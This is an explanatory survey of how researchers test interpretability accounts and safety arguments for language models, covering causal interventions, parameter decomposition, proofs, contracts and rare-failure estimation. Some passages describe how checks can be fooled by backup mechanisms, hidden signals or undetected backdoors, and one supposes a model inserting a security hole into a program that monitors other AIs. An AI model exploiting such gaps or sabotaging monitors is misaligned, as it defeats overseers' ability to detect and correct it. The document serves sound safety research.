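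Gao and colleagues suggest two ways around this difficulty. One is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between the two at every layer. In an early test, they changed the type of opening quotation mark represented in the sparse model, translated the change, and made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with the other type. The second is to do this only for a narrow and important kind of behaviour, possibly refusal or deception. They haven't yet reported doing so.

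Architecture can impose some division too. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many MLP blocks. This tells us which blocks run, but not what they compute or what information they pass to each other, because almost all the weights inside the blocks are nonzero and the blocks still write to the shared stream. A more reliable method is to train D and A as two separate networks and join them with a few lines of ordinary code. The refusal rule then holds because an engineer wrote it, and D affects the answer only through its one-bit output. This still leaves open whether A itself divides into a top level and separable parts.

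### How large a model the picture has been shown to fit

OpenAI's sparse models come closest so far to dividing into a top level and separable parts, but they are tiny by commercial standards. Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. They warn that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large. They also allow that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description, in which case better tools wouldn't help.

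Ordinary models divide into a top level and separable parts only in some cases. On some prompts, the steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, are separable in this way. Anthropic has released its tracing tools so outside researchers can look for such steps in smaller open models. But in the models of 2 to 4 billion weights that Li and Subramani tested, most tasks had no set of parts that was both stable across examples and specific to the task. None of these studies recovered a rule like "refuse if D(x) = 1, otherwise return A(x)" that holds for every prompt a language model might receive. For now, anyone who wants to rely on such a rule has to build it around the networks, which works for models of any size.

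## How to tell whether a top-level account is true of the network

Suppose researchers study a trained language model and conclude that it follows the refusal rule. They can test this by overwriting the value that D supposedly passes on and checking whether the model's output changes as the rule implies. They can't confirm it by reading D or A, because both are opaque.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

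Take a small network that adds three digits, a, b and c. Researchers claim that it first computes a + b, stores the result at a certain place inside the network, and then adds c. They don't know how it does either addition.

To test the claim, they run the network on 2, 3, 4, which gives 9, and on 5, 1, 7, which gives 13. They then repeat the first run, but overwrite the contents of that place with its contents from the second run. If the claim is right, the place now holds 6 and the output should be 10. Other possibilities lead to other outputs:

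| What the place really holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| a alone | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| a + b + c | 13 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it in 2021 as a test of causal abstraction. An account is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the account's variables to places in the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. The adder has 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs, few enough to try them all. For a language model, researchers try a sample of pairs and report the share of swaps that give the predicted output. If 3,000 random swaps all succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for pairs drawn the same way is one in 1,000.

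The test also works on the refusal rule. If researchers copy D's value from a nerve-agent request into a run on a request for a bread recipe, the model should refuse to give the recipe. If they copy the value the other way, the model should return whatever A produces for the nerve-agent request. Swapping D's value between the bread request and a request for a poem should change nothing, because D returns 0 on both. If that swap makes the model write the recipe as a poem, the part of the network they swapped carries more than D's one bit.

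Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, uses swaps that should make no difference if the account is true. Researchers replace the network's internal values with values from randomly chosen inputs that are equivalent according to the account, then measure how much of the network's performance remains. In the adder, they can overwrite the place during the run on 2, 3, 4 with its contents from a run on 1, 4, 9, because 2 + 3 = 1 + 4. The output should still be 9, but if the place holds only a, it will be 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. Researchers also replace values that are irrelevant according to the account with values from unrelated inputs, which tests whether the rest of the network is in fact irrelevant.

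Researchers can use both methods without knowing how the network adds, but they won't learn how it adds from the results. A network that looked up a + b in a table of 100 entries would pass both.

### Conditions on every step

Both methods judge an account mainly by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this doesn't directly check whether the intermediate values match. They divide the network into a chain of steps and require the account to have the same number of steps. One function translates the network's internal numbers into the account's symbols, such as "a + b = 6", and another translates symbols back into internal numbers. An account must then meet four conditions, which they call axioms:

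| | One step on its own | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare the intermediate value** | Give the account's step the value that the network had just before it. The result should match the network's next value. | Run the account from the original input. Its value at this point should match the network's. |
| **Compare the final output** | Let the account carry out this step and the network all the others. The output should stay the same. | Let the account carry out every step up to this one and the network the rest. The output should stay the same. |

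Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution, so researchers can check all four by sampling.

An account can meet the conditions on single steps without meeting the cumulative ones at the same ε. If an account has ten steps and each is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole chain can be wrong on up to 10%. With 100 such steps, it can be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known analysis of a network trained on modular addition, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, gave evidence for the single steps but not for the chain.

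In their own case study, they trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. They concluded that the first of its two blocks sorts the formula into clauses and the second tries different settings of the variables (at most 32 settings are possible). Attention patterns weren't enough to explain the second block, so they fitted decision trees to its behaviour.

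The account describes the opaque component D only as "call D", so D meets the single-step conditions trivially, but the boundary around D still needs testing. Researchers can test it by reading D's verdict as one bit, erasing everything D wrote, writing back a standard pattern for that bit, and running the rest of the model. If the output stays the same on 99.9% of prompts, the rest of the model needs only that bit from D on those prompts. The other 0.1% could still include every prompt on which D sends A a hidden signal.

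### How a false account can pass

A network may do the same job in two places. Suppose it contains detectors D₁ and D₂ and refuses if either returns 1, but researchers have found only D₁. When they copy a 1 from D₁ into the run on the bread recipe, the model refuses, as their account predicts. When they copy a 0 into the run on the nerve-agent request, the account predicts that the model will answer, but D₂ still makes it refuse. The account would therefore pass every swap that copies in a 1 and fail every swap that copies in a 0. An evaluator who forced D₁ to 0 to find out what A can do would see only refusals, and might conclude that A contains no dangerous knowledge.

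Some backup mechanisms in a network act only when the main one fails. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 Small that contribute little to naming a person in a sentence until someone removes the heads that normally do it. Because of such backups, removing the main mechanism may barely change the output, which can make that mechanism look unimportant.

Ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes, can also put the network into a state that no prompt produces. Suppose a component D writes +1 for a dangerous prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and researchers remove D by writing 0. A model that refuses whenever the value is above 0.5 will now answer every prompt, while one that refuses whenever it is above −0.5 will refuse every prompt. The two models behave identically on every real prompt, so the ablation results differ only because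 of where the threshold happens to lie. Using D's average value instead of 0 doesn't solve the problem. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, the average is −0.98, which is close to the value for "harmless" only because dangerous prompts are rare in the sample.

Interchange interventions use values from real runs, but they combine a value from one prompt with the rest of the network's state on another, and that combination may never occur naturally.

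### Removing parts in the most damaging combination

Two parts of a network may cancel each other out. If one adds 10 to the score for a word and the other subtracts 10, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who removes them together will conclude that neither matters. Removing only one would change the score and show that both matter.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces adversarial parameter decomposition, a method designed to catch such cases. It splits each of a model's weight matrices, except those that convert tokens to numbers and back, into a sum of much simpler matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads the network's activity along one direction and writes along another. The researchers applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on general text. About 10,000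 subcomponents were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

A separate network learns to predict which subcomponents each token needs. A subcomponent counts as unneeded only if removing it, fully or partly, together with any selection of other unneeded ones, leaves the output unchanged. With about 9,800 unneeded subcomponents per token, there are around 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ selections even without partial removals, which is too many to test them all. The method therefore tries random selections and also searches for the most damaging one by repeatedly adjusting the removals in whichever direction makes the output worse.

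The search also rules out one kind of fake explanation. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for each training text, have each set reproduce the model's output on its text, and call all the other sets unneeded for that text. This explanation would match the model perfectly on every training text but reveal nothing about how the model works. It would fail the stricter test, because leaving some of the supposedly unneeded weights on would ruin the output.

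The two tests gave very different results for the same prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that could produce "her" with all the others removed, and six were enough. Some of the six carry the information that a princess is female, and the others respond to the verb "lost". With these six alone, the probability rose to 90%, and they also produced "her" after "The lady lost". But when the most damaging selection of the other subcomponents was removed, the probability fell below 0.05%, because the six can't suppress other parts of the network that raise the probability of different words. A set chosen to withstand such removals had 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability fell to 44%.

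The weaker test can also wrongly suggest that a whole layer doesn't matter. After "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 55%. Removing what the attention heads in one early layer contribute at that point cuts this to 1.5%, so the layer matters. But the same removal left the probability near 100% in a version of the model with all but 158 relevant subcomponents switched off. When the researchers also chose the other removals adversarially, the probability fell to 2%.

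Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem probably affects much existing research that identifies circuits by removing everything else. Mondorf and colleagues, for example, found their task circuits this way.

### Adding up local explanations

Robustness to removals matters because researchers have to build any general account from explanations of particular inputs. Suppose the set S₁ explains the output on text x₁, and S₂ explains it on x₂. If both explanations are robust, the combined set S₁ ∪ S₂ should work for both texts. On x₁, the combined set contains S₁ plus some subcomponents that x₁ doesn't need. The stricter test covers this selection, so the output should stay the same. The same argument applies to x₂. Researchers could in principle keep combining sets this way, moving from single texts to narrow tasks and eventually to the whole model.

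The six-part explanation of "her" comes with no such guarantee. Adding parts used to explain another sentence could bring back some of what the six can't suppress.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for this. They measured how far removals shifted the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. At 40, the altered model gives almost no probability to the words the original expects. Accuracy is also limited. With only the subcomponents marked as needed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training.

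They don't aim for complete robustness, because a persistent enough search can add up harmless noise from unused parts until it changes the output. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that somebody might realistically make. This seems sensible for editing a model, but a safety claim also needs to cover prompts designed by an attacker. The adversary in this method chooses only which parts to remove, and the texts come from ordinary data, so the method doesn't test whether its predictions of which parts are needed would be right on such prompts.

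The decomposition also differs from a small circuit that calls opaque functions. Each part of the decomposition is about as simple as a part can be, but there are thousands of them, and the graphs that connect them show only how strongly one part influenced another on a given prompt. Nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph, and the top level remains unexplained.

### Checking a method against a known mechanism

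Researchers can also test an interpretation method on a network whose mechanism they know. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes such a test of cross-layer transcoders, the kind of substitute that Ameisen and colleagues used to draw attribution graphs for Claude. The task was to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 11. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had shown that certain neurons in GPT-2 Small raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years.

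The substitute recovered only part of this mechanism. Although the texts that most strongly activated its leading features suggested a comparison of numbers, the feature that contributed most to predicting 18 raised the scores of high numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. If the war began in 1790, this feature would still favour 1762. Another influential feature worked only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for 11. One feature favoured smaller numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

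A trace of the 1711 prompt could therefore look convincing and still describe something closer to a set of special cases than a general comparison. Goodfire gives two reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers chose the features using a single prompt, and using many might have given a cleaner picture. They also measured each feature's effect in isolation, which may misrepresent how the features work together.

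### What an opaque part costs in a proof

All of these tests sample inputs or interventions. A mathematical proof about a network covers every case, and its length is another measure of understanding. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses this work, which ARC (the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit) supported. A brute-force proof runs the network on every input and gives the exact accuracy, but it is very long. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes almost no work, but the result is useless. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure are shorter for the same bound, or give a better bound for the same length.

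A toy version of the refusal model shows how an opaque part makes a model harder to verify. A prompt has 20 bits. D reads only the first 10, and A reads only the last 10 and returns one bit. Suppose D, A and the whole model always give the right output, but we have to prove it. Suppose also that once we understand D, we can prove in a few lines that it flags a prompt exactly when the first bit is 1, and that this is correct.

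| What we know and check | Runs needed | Accuracy we can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the structure; run the whole model on every prompt | 1,048,576 | 100% |
| The refusal rule; run D and A on all their inputs | 2,048 | 100% |
| The refusal rule and how D works; run A on all its inputs | 1,024 | 100% |
| The same, but run A on only 768 of its inputs | 768 | 87.5% |
| The same, but never run A | 0 | 50% |

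We have to count A's unchecked inputs as possible errors. In the fourth row, these are a quarter of A's inputs. But D flags half of all prompts, and the model refuses those whatever A returns, so at most one eighth of prompts can go wrong. Understanding D saves 1,024 runs, and the refusal rule limits how many prompts A's errors can affect. We can only check A by enumerating its inputs, or leave some unchecked and accept a weaker bound.

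This example needs fewer runs mostly because D and A read different bits. In the original refusal rule, both read the whole prompt, so running A on all its inputs takes as many runs as testing the whole model.

ARC considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run, even for researchers who understand a great deal about the networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour being explained. For example, suppose one neuron in an image model detects curves and passes the result to a later neuron. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, we would have to show that no third neuron cancels the signal. Each possible interaction like this adds a worst-case error to the proof's bound, and together the errors make the bound loose.

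### Counting what remains unexplained

ARC therefore works on heuristic explanations, which assume there is no further structure until someone points it out (the presumption of independence). A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate, which new evidence can overturn. For the network that picks the largest number, ARC's estimate of the accuracy was much closer to the truth than the proven bounds.

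To measure how good such an explanation is, ARC uses surprise accounting, which counts in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise. Every detail of an explanation that could have been otherwise also adds bits to the total, so merely listing a result doesn't count as explaining it.

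ARC's example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs that returns TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values. The circuit has two halves, each with seven AND and OR gates and some NOT gates, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. Without an explanation, we would expect each output to be TRUE or FALSE with equal probability, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

Suppose we understand only the top level, the final OR gate, and not the two halves that feed into it. An OR gate with random inputs returns TRUE three quarters of the time. Specifying that the gate is OR rather than AND takes 1 bit. The 256 TRUE outputs, each with probability 3/4, add 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107 bits. Understanding this one gate removes more than half of the surprise, but it doesn't explain why the output is TRUE every time.

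The reason lies in how the two halves are built. Wherever one has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate, and the NOTs also follow a regular pattern. Together, these make one half the exact opposite of the other, so one of them must be TRUE on every input. Describing the pattern takes 23 bits (15 for the NOTs, 7 for the gates and 1 for the final OR gate) and leaves nothing unexplained. The pattern of NOTs alone would have helped very little, reducing the total only from 107.25 bits to 107.17.

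Suppose instead that we never open the halves, but run both on all 256 inputs and find that they always disagree. This contract between opaque parts is true, and it implies that the output is always TRUE. But we can't explain any of the 256 disagreements, so by the same accounting the contract carries 256 bits of surprise. We have only moved the surprise from the output to the parts. The missing explanation matters when we can't test every input. If we had checked only 100, the disagreements would be no more than a successful sample, but knowing the pattern of gates would justify confidence about the other 156.

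A heuristic explanation misses structure that nobody has pointed out, such as a backdoor. ARC expects researchers will need to develop the explanation alongside the model during training, partly to account for possible backdoors. It is still working on algorithms to find such explanations for neural networks.

### What safety assessments have drawn from such accounts

AI companies already have to argue that their models are safe enough to use, and so far these arguments don't depend on a verified top-level account. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning harmful aims or tendencies in a model. They cover what its models can do covertly, how much harm to expect from misalignment, how well safeguards would limit that harm, and whether the company has considered the right threats. None of these claims is about understanding how the models work.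 To argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears in all contexts, Anthropic cites experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and an alignment assessment. A separate claim covers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and the report acknowledges that some forms of this may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

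Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not examine the models' internals. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

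In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor them by reading their output. The team wants to improve monitoring of models' internal activity. It also investigates incidents in which models have misbehaved, where the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

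Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made a similar choice. It considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise", and it no longer aims to prove that a model is aligned. It would rather gather evidence about single incidents. For example, if a model adds a security hole to a program that monitors other AIs, investigators need to know whether the model was scheming or confused. They could learn this from an account that is true only of that run, although a backup mechanism or an unrealistic ablation could still mislead them.

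## How errors in opaque parts combine

An accurate account of one run may explain an incident, but a claim about future runs also needs to cover how often the parts fail and how their failures combine. Suppose the refusal rule correctly describes the detector-and-answerer model, and testers have measured the error rates of D and A separately.

### Contracts

A contract for a component has two halves, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The component satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. Two contracts are enough for the detector-and-answerer model:

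- If a prompt is dangerous, D returns 1.
- If a prompt is not dangerous, A's answer to it is harmless.

If D returns 1, the model refuses, which is harmless. If D returns 0, the prompt isn't dangerous, because D returns 1 for every dangerous prompt. A's assumption therefore holds, and its answer is harmless. So the model never gives a harmful answer as long as D and A satisfy their contracts, however they work.

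Real components don't always satisfy their contracts. If two components each satisfy their contracts on 99% of prompts, both do so on at least 98%, because the failures cover at most 2% of prompts. In general, the probability that at least one component fails is at most the sum of the components' separate failure probabilities, a result called the union bound.

A contract also counts as satisfied whenever its assumption is false. If dangerous prompts are rare, a detector that misses all of them still satisfies its contract on almost every prompt, so testers need to know what share of the dangerous prompts D flags.

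### Chains and backups

Failures combine differently in a chain, where every part has to work, and in a set of backups, where one working part is enough.

| Each part fails 1% of the time | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of ten parts | 10% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Two detectors, either of which is enough | 0% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Three detectors, any of which is enough | 0% | 0.0001% | 1% |

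For the chain, the union bound gives 10% and independence gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, so wrongly assuming independence underestimates the failure rate by less than half a percentage point. With the same mistake, the true failure rate can be 100 times the estimate for two detectors and 10,000 times the estimate for three. Like the union bound, the ρ-stability condition in prover-estimator debate avoids any assumption about how errors in subclaims depend on one another.

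Even weak dependence matters for backups. If two detectors each miss 1% of dangerous prompts and the correlation between their misses is only 0.1, they jointly miss about 0.11%, 11 times the figure for independent detectors. Misses can be correlated even when the detectors don't influence each other. Suppose 2% of dangerous prompts are in cipher, and each detector independently misses a random half of only those prompts. Each still misses 1% of dangerous prompts, but together they miss 0.5%.

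Testing the detectors separately can't rule out that both miss the same prompts. About 300 dangerous prompts without a miss are enough to show that one detector misses fewer than 1%. Showing that fewer than 0.01% get past both takes about 30,000 prompts, all run through both detectors, without a joint miss.

### Machines that combine proofs with tests

Engineers already use contracts to analyse machines with learned parts. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated car that has to brake before it gets too close to the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera that relies on machine learning, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar has a guarantee of accuracy that holds if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser has one that holds if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has none.

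When both guarantees apply, the radar and the laser are each within half a metre of the true distance. The median of the three readings is then also within half a metre, whatever the camera reports, because the median must be the radar reading, the laser reading, or a camera reading between the two. Vin and colleagues prove this in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The two guarantees cover 35% of the simulated situations, so all the testing can go to the other 65%.

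After eight hours of simulation, the combined argument shows with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole car as one opaque system for the same time gives only 91.55%, which the combined argument exceeds within 15 minutes. In a second case study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. Proofs covering 53% of situations raise its guaranteed success rate from 99.61% to 99.81%, halving the failures the guarantee allows. The AI tool Claude Code wrote these proofs in a few minutes. Its mistakes couldn't create a false guarantee, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks the proofs.

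A guarantee of 94.59% still allows about one failure in 18 cases, and it applies to the simulator, not to a road. Vin and colleagues simplified both machines and assumed that the sensor guarantees held. The union bound holds even if the components' failures depend on each other, but multiplying the confidence levels of different pieces of evidence is valid only if the pieces are independent.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) use proofs instead of statistics in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. In their main example, a neural network steers a car in a crosswind. They prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

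At each step, the network N reads the previous sensor value s and the current one s′, and returns a change in sideways velocity. Its contract is that if both readings are within 3.25 of the centre of the road, then

|N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

Let p and p′ be the car's true positions at those two steps. If neither the steering nor the wind changed, the car would move by the same amount again and end up at 2p′ − p. Its next position is therefore 2p′ − p, plus N, plus the change in the wind. The contract keeps N within 1.25 of s − 2s′. If the sensor were perfect, s − 2s′ would cancel 2p′ − p exactly, but sensor errors can leave a remainder of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 0.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 3 from the centre, and the next reading is within 3.25. The contract's assumption therefore holds again, and the argument repeats for as long as the car drives.

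This proof covers every function that satisfies the contract, so it does not depend on the network's internals. A specialised solver separately checks that the actual network satisfies the contract. Daggitt and colleagues also prove that a medical device with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time, using a continuous model of the device. Both results require a mathematical model of the machine and a contract that a solver can check.

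### Why language models are harder

Nobody has an inequality that defines a dangerous prompt. Even for robots, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want contracts to specify much more than an output format. A component that reports a pedestrian should also report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which its report is reliable, and be able to output "unknown". A detector of dangerous prompts could also have "unknown" as a third output, and the model would refuse whenever it occurred. But someone would still have to define the cases in which D must not output 0. Zheng and colleagues prefer to use large models as assistants and have other software check their output wherever someone can state what counts as correct.

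The second difficulty is that a component's inputs depend on the rest of the system. Suppose testers write 1,000 dangerous prompts, 900 in plain language and 100 disguised. D catches all the plain ones and misses all the disguised ones, so it misses 10%. A has also learned to decline dangerous requests, which makes it a backup for D. Tested alone, A gives harmful answers to 1% of the plain prompts and 30% of the disguised ones, which is 39 prompts, or 3.9%. Multiplying the two error rates gives a predicted rate of 10% × 3.9% = 0.39%. But only the disguised prompts get past D, and A gives harmful answers to 30 of them, so the true rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

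The correct calculation multiplies D's miss rate by A's failure rate on the prompts that D misses, which gives 10% × 30% = 3%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recommends conditional rates like this for agents, which are language models that take actions. In its design, one layer checks a plan against instructions and policies, a second checks that the agent may act in its surroundings, and a third controls its movements. If each layer works 99% of the time, the union bound guarantees that all three work at once at least 97% of the time.

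Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to estimate these rates well. The same instruction can produce different plans, and each step of a plan depends on the steps before it, so formulas for independent samples don't apply. Every update to the language model requires new measurements. If one model runs several layers, a single error can make them all fail. Bensalem and colleagues say that this correlation makes the guarantee too cautious but not invalid. That is true of a chain, which fails least often when its layers fail together, but it would not be true of two copies of a model that are supposed to back each other up.

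### Fair parts, unfair systems

Some guarantees can fail for a whole system even if every part fully satisfies its own. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) study individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people. Each task has a measure of the distance between any two people, and their chances of a positive outcome may differ by no more than that distance.

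Suppose Alice and Bob are equally qualified for a job, so their distance for that task is 0. A recruiter treats them fairly by bidding to show each of them a job advertisement 50% of the time. A shop bids for Alice 80% of the time and for Bob 20%, which is fair by its own measure because Alice is much more interested in household goods. The web page has room for one advertisement, and the shop wins whenever both bid. Alice therefore sees the job advertisement 20% × 50% = 10% of the time, and Bob sees it 80% × 50% = 40% of the time.

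Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with nontrivial measures, some pair of fair classifiers fails in this way whatever rule decides between competing bids. One remedy is to pick an advertiser at random before anyone bids, then run only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Alice and Bob each see the job advertisement 25% of the time, but the page shows fewer advertisements overall.

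Fair decisions on a single task can also be unfair in combination. Suppose two colleges each independently admit one applicant with probability 10% and another with probability 20%. The applicants' chances of at least one place are then 19% and 36%. If the fairness measure allows a gap of 10 points, each college meets it, but together they produce a gap of 17 points. The problem disappears at higher admission rates, where chances of 50% and 60% become 75% and 84%, a gap of 9 points.

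Definitions that compare groups can fail for a different reason. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of admission, while half of group A has a 50% chance and the other half is certain to get in. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies twice, the average chance of getting in at least once is 93.75% for group B and 87.5% for group A, although no two people's chances have moved further apart. A system can also pass a test of group averages when it shouldn't. A recruiter whose ads reach too few women could bid more for all women and restore the balance with men, yet still miss new mothers because sellers of household goods outbid the recruiter for them.

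Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) show in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that two stages, each fair on its own, can combine into an arbitrarily unfair process. Suppose a company divides 100 equally qualified people into ten fixed teams of ten and hires one team at random. Everyone has a 10% chance of being hired, so this stage is fair. The company then promotes the whole team if it hired team 3, and nobody otherwise. This stage also passes a fairness check, because it treats all members of the hired team alike. But people in team 3 are certain to be promoted if hired, while equally qualified people in other teams have no chance of promotion. A malicious employer could do something similar by usually placing minority candidates in teams with a stronger majority candidate, who then gets the promotion. A well-meaning employer could do it accidentally by giving each minority hire a more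 experienced mentor.

Privacy losses, by contrast, add up to a predictable total, because each analysis's limit holds for every dataset, regardless of what the other analyses publish. Fairness within a team compares people only with their teammates, who are chosen at the hiring stage. The recruiter's fairness covers only its own bids, but the shop's bids affect which of those succeed.

A guarantee composes if it holds in every situation the other parts can create and limits the quantity that matters for the whole system. The contract for the steering network composes because the proof shows that the car never leaves the range of readings the contract covers. An error rate measured on last month's prompts doesn't, because other components can change which prompts a part receives. Dwork and colleagues repair the hiring example by making the first stage fair for every promotion rule in a stated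 family, which roughly requires that similar people have similar chances of joining similar teams. The company can then change the promotion rule within that family without redesigning how it hires.

### A default when nobody knows the correlation

People often have to estimate how often failures happen together without knowing how the failures are related. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) examines the common default of estimating the average of a product XY as the average of X times the average of Y until there is a reason not to.

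The first example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the default gives a probability of 1/(ln N)² that x and x + 2 are both prime. That suggests about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and infinitely many in total. Mathematicians have since found reasons to raise the estimate by about 30%, mainly that x + 2 is odd whenever x is odd, but they still expect infinitely many pairs.

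The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. In fact 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Until someone notices this, the method gives a false conclusion a probability of 1, because its probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

If two detectors each miss 1% of cases, the default estimate, which treats their misses as independent, is that both miss 0.01%. Learning that they share training data would be a reason to raise that estimate, but the default doesn't determine by how much. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a general method for such estimates should have, and know of no method that has them all. They also expect that a valid new argument can sometimes make an estimate worse. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic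 Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that a method shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of ARC compared the default with other ways to estimate the probability of rare failures. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words. A "failure" meant that the model's top prediction was a particular token. They ran each model about four billion times on each kind of input to find tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate those probabilities.

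Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then weights the results to correct for the change. If the altered distribution makes a failing input 1,000 times as likely, each appearance of that input counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The method works only if it finds some failing inputs.

The alternative splits each of the model's final internal states into two uncorrelated pieces and treats them as independent. Pairing every first piece with every second piece turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the alternative because it doesn't need a failing input, so it might still work when nobody can find one.

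Uncorrelated pieces can still depend on each other. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x². In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the independence assumption mostly leads to overestimates for rare events. Their method replaces the assumption with a series of easier steps. For example, it could estimate a probability of one in a billion as the product of nine successive one-in-ten chances, each a step closer to the failure. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, their method did better in two of the three small models and about equally well in the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, as a safety audit might, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

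Other recent work keeps the prompt fixed and studies the randomness in a model's output. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety training often makes bad outputs rare without removing them. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust a copy of the model's weights until the rare output becomes common, sample from the copy, and correct for the change. They tested more than 300 events on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. For one type of event with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On the smaller model, 128 samples gave only rough estimates, usually within a factor of about 16 of the truth, but 128 ordinary samples would almost certainly not have included the event at all.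 In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift their sampling to partly written outputs that seem to be heading towards the failure.

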